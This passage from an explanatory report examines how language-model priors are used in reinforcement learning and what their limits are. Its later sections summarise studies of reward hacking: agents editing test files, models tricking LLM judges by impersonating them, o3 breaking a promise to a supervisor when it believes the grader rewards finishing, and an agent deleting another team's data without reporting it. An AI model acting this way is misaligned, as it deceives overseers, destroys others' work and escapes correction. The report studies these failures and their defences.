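| Distil | 50,000 | $25, plus the small network | $375, plus the small network |

Storing a language model's answers saves more queries when the program's descriptions of situations repeat. GPT-3 needed to judge only four phrases to supply the island robot's extra reward, however long the robot trained. PriorZero's prompts include the recent history of the game, so few would repeat. Distillation has the same weakness as behaviour cloning, since the small network copies the large model's mistakes and has no examples to follow in situations the 50,000 answers don't cover.

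Whether the queries save money depends on how much a step costs. Jain and Grossmann's agent saved 960,000 steps on the easiest BabyAI task by asking for advice at every fifth of its 120,000 steps. At 500 tokens a query and $1 per million tokens, its 24,000 queries would cost $12. A machine that rents for $2 an hour and simulates 1,000 steps a second would run the 960,000 saved steps in 16 minutes, for about 50 cents, so the advice would cost more than it saved. A real robot taking ten steps a second would need almost 27 hours to run the same steps, which would cost much more than $12.

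### Describing, checking and waiting

The token price doesn't include the work of describing the agent's situation in words. Zidan and colleagues point out that language models operate on text tokens and lack a grounded understanding of the continuous physical world. A program therefore has to turn a force or a distance into a phrase such as "close to", and an engineer has to decide whether that means ten centimetres or a metre. The household tasks and text adventures don't need this work because their situations already come as text.

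A person also has to check the descriptions. If they compare 300 random descriptions with the true situation and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, because at 1% the chance of seeing no error would be $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. At a minute each, this takes five hours, and it has to be repeated for each new sensor or software version. The check can easily miss rare objects. If the program describes ice as floor and ice appears in one situation in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 descriptions involves ice. When ice does appear, the language model will give confident advice based on the wrong description.

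Language models respond too slowly for some uses. If a robot acts ten times a second and an answer takes two seconds, the advice is 20 actions out of date when it arrives. The robot arm that must not hit a person needed a distance of 1.3 metres with a delay of half a second. If a language model had to judge each camera image and this raised the delay to 2.5 seconds, the arm would need $(1.6+1)\times2.5=6.5$ metres. A model can still choose the arm's next task, or write a reward function or a rule beforehand, because none of these needs an answer within a fraction of a second.

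### Memorised games and changed rules

Zork I, one of the games in the PriorZero experiments, dates from around 1980, and complete solutions are easy to find online. A language model's training data may include one. The model's suggestions would then be memorized from this game and useless in a new one.

The language model probably had not memorised a solution to Detective, another of the games, because the agent without a language model learned faster at first. With a memorised solution, PriorZero should have led from the start. The model's fairly small size, 3 billion parameters, also makes memorisation less likely. Partial memories, such as the rough layout of a map, could still have helped in Zork I. BabyAI generates its levels at random, so it has no solutions to memorise. PriorZero's average advantage there was only 0.03, although the agent without a language model was already doing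 well on most levels.

One could test for memorisation by changing the game without changing its difficulty, for example by swapping east and west throughout the map or renaming the key a "spike". If the language model's advantage disappears, it came from memory or from the names. If the agent does worse than one without a language model, the prior is misleading it, just as deceptive pictures misled human players in a study by Dubey and colleagues.

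The harm from a wrong prior depends on how the algorithm uses it. Suppose a language model has memorized the old map and gives the old direction a probability of 0.95 and the new one 0.01. If an agent chooses among five suggestions sampled from the language model, the list will include the right direction only 5% of the time. PriorZero averages the language model's probabilities with those of its world model. With 12 actions and an untrained world model, the right direction gets $\tfrac12(0.01)+\tfrac12(1/12)\approx0.047$, compared with 0.083 from the world model alone. The search can still overcome this disadvantage, which shrinks as the world model learns.

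Tests with new or altered games give mixed results. Claude Fable 5 finished more than half of the public ARC-AGI-3 games in an ordinary set-up, so it cannot have relied on remembered solutions alone. In Messenger, LED-WM's success rate fell by almost half when movements were combined in new ways. LED-WM learned to read from its training games rather than from general text, so its failure shows that an agent that learns to read this way can depend on unintended regularities.

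Safe behaviour can also depend on how hard the task is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often language-model agents exploit flaws in a task instead of doing it. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. The suggested explanation is that their training suppresses cheating only when they can find an honest solution. A developer who tests a model only on manageable tasks will therefore overestimate its reliability.

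### A judgement of safety against a guarantee

A shield blocks every violation if the engineer's model of the environment is right, whereas a language model misjudges some cases. The method of Lou and colleagues caught 98.0% of violations, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. That is accurate enough for a cost signal, which only has to point learning in the right direction. If the method were the last safeguard before an action, it would miss about 20 of every 1,000 dangerous proposals. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 1,000, it could miss only about one in 20,000.

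As the agent improves, a larger share of the judge's alarms are false. Suppose violations made up a fifth of the situations in which the one-in-ten figure was measured. Among 1,000 situations, the judge would correctly flag 196 of the 200 violations and wrongly flag about 22 of the 800 safe situations, or 2.7%. If a better agent breaks the rule only once in 1,000 steps, the same judge produces about 28 false alarms for every correct one. A person reviewing the alarms may well stop paying attention.

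Language-model judges work best when the violation is obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on, for instance by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the program. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But many safety decisions are ambiguous, like the one about the printer cartridge that comes with a subscription.

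The error rate can also rise during training. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain that penalising whatever a monitor detects can reinforce the misbehaviour it misses. A monitor that works well at the start may therefore stop detecting misbehaviour later. They cite models that learned to cheat too subtly for a language-model judge to detect, and others that tricked the judge by impersonating it. The Road Runner agent similarly exploited a corner of the screen where its learned Blocker didn't recognise danger, a gap that a correctly computed shield would not have.

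Shields fail when their model is wrong, but the model's assumptions are explicit, so an engineer can check them, for example by measuring whether water ever flows into the tank faster than 2 litres per second. When a language model labels an action safe, nobody can list the assumptions behind that label. It therefore makes sense to have a language model draft the rules, a person check them, and a shield enforce them, at least where the danger can be written down. PROCO did part of this, since researchers checked its language model's cost function against real unsafe samples.

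### What further training changes

Further reinforcement learning can change how a language model uses what it knows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run to find out whether the model increasingly does what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the program or model that scores its answers. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

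Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be a poor test, because a capable model may suspect a trick. The researchers instead trained the model further on invented articles and textbooks that presented the preference as a fact. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a coding style $f$ and the developer, $D$, prefers the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

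$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G\text{ prefers }f,\;D\text{ opposes it})-\text{rate}_f(G\text{ opposes }f,\;D\text{ prefers it}).$$

The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both the grader and the developer, 1 for one that always follows the grader, and −1 for one that always follows the developer. Having two opposed parties matters because, with only the grader, a model might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users like it too.

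Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. The gap stayed small and changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and developers, or between either group and a fictional EU law, so the change was not just greater obedience to everyone. The method also gave sensible results on models with known behavior. For a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the average gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

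In the most worrying test, which was about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
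|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's belief about the grader influenced the late version more than the early one, but these figures don't show that the model became less honest overall. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one did. Before training on any documents, the early version already broke its promise well over 40% of the time.

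The model's knowledge from text survived reinforcement learning, but the model increasingly used it to satisfy the grader. The late version learned from documents what each party wanted, and used that information more consistently than the early version did. A household agent with the same tendency would still know that vases are fragile, but might break one wherever it believed that the grader didn't check.

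The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, and the result doesn't show which features of o3's training produced the effect.

### Why a rare habit can spread

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads in a population, also describes training. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every answer by its reward and then rescales. If a share $T$ of answers has some trait, and answers with and without it earn average rewards of $R_1$ and $R_0$, the share changes by

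$$\Delta T=\frac{T(1-T)(R_1-R_0)}{T R_1+(1-T)R_0}.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the trait and the reward. An absent trait has $T=0$ and never spreads, but a rare one can spread quickly because each update multiplies its odds by $R_1/R_0$. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a trait that starts in 1% of answers passes half after 12 updates. One that starts in 0.01% needs 23, so making an unwanted trait a hundred times rarer beforehand only about doubles the number of updates needed.

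Training can change a prior in ways the developer did not intend to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes simulations in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits that tended to accompany high-quality actions became more common, and traits that tended to accompany low-quality actions became less common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that variety in training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety let reward-seeking prevail even from a very low starting probability.

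For example, suppose each environment has its own useful habit, which works only there and starts out 100 times as likely there as reward-seeking, which works in all of them. Suppose also that training multiplies the weight of reward-seeking by $e^6\approx400$. With $n$ environments, each gets only $1/n$ of the training, so the weight of each habit is multiplied by $e^{6/n}$. After training, the habit is still 100 times as likely as reward-seeking if there is one environment, but only about 5 times as likely if there are two. With ten, reward-seeking is more than twice as likely as the habit.

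This is awkward for developers, because variety is also the usual way to make skills transfer to new tasks. However, the habit in this example is tied to one environment. If a general habit of honesty earned reward everywhere, variety would favor it as much as it favors reward-seeking.

### How often current models cheat

Finished models cheat at very different rates. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting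 it.

All these models were pretrained on huge amounts of human text, which contains plenty of warnings against deleting a colleague's work, but that doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on those warnings. The tracker can't show where the differences between models come from, because it tests finished models and not the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The models differ in pretraining, size, safety training and reward design, any of which could contribute. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't train on them, but 25 scenarios are still a small sample of what agents do.

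Developers can also reduce cheating without changing the model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed loopholes in the tasks cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

### Keeping the prior

Many developers use a KL penalty to keep a model near its starting point. Under simplifying assumptions, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that if a strategy earns $\rho$ more reward than the alternative and the penalty has weight $\beta$, training ultimately multiplies the strategy's odds by $e^{\rho/\beta}$.

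When two strategies earn the same reward, $\rho$ is zero and the prior preference between them doesn't change. This is a good argument for the penalty, since many of a model's habits don't affect its reward. But suppose a model initially cheats 1% of the time, and cheating earns 1 point more than honest work. With $\beta=1$ it ends up cheating 2.7% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$, 99.6%. Xiong and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 for PriorZero's language model. Training usually stops well before this limit, so the formula overstates the drift in practice, but a small penalty evidently can't hold back a habit that increases reward.

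A larger penalty also holds back good new strategies, because the penalty depends only on distance from the prior. In this example, keeping the cheating below 5% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.61, and the same penalty would keep an excellent new strategy below 5% if it had the same starting probability and advantage.

Developers can instead make good behaviour part of what they reward. OpenAI researchers trained models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found broad improvements on tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, in 100 training steps of 512 attempts each. The model improved in fields outside its training and better resisted prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and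 Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models and newer models had less room to improve.

Such training must also avoid teaching the model only what its graders like. The paper by Højmark and colleagues cites a 2025 experiment in which alignment training carried over significantly less when the model was more aware of its graders. A reward-seeking model can pass every honesty test if it believes honesty is rewarded, so good scores after training on principles are weaker evidence than they seem.

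Hu and colleagues try to separate what the model learns by cheating from what it learns by doing the task properly. Their method, GRAFT, directs the updates from attempts that a monitor flags into a designated set of parameters, and deletes those parameters after training. This prevented cheating, including some kinds the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the task. So far they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.
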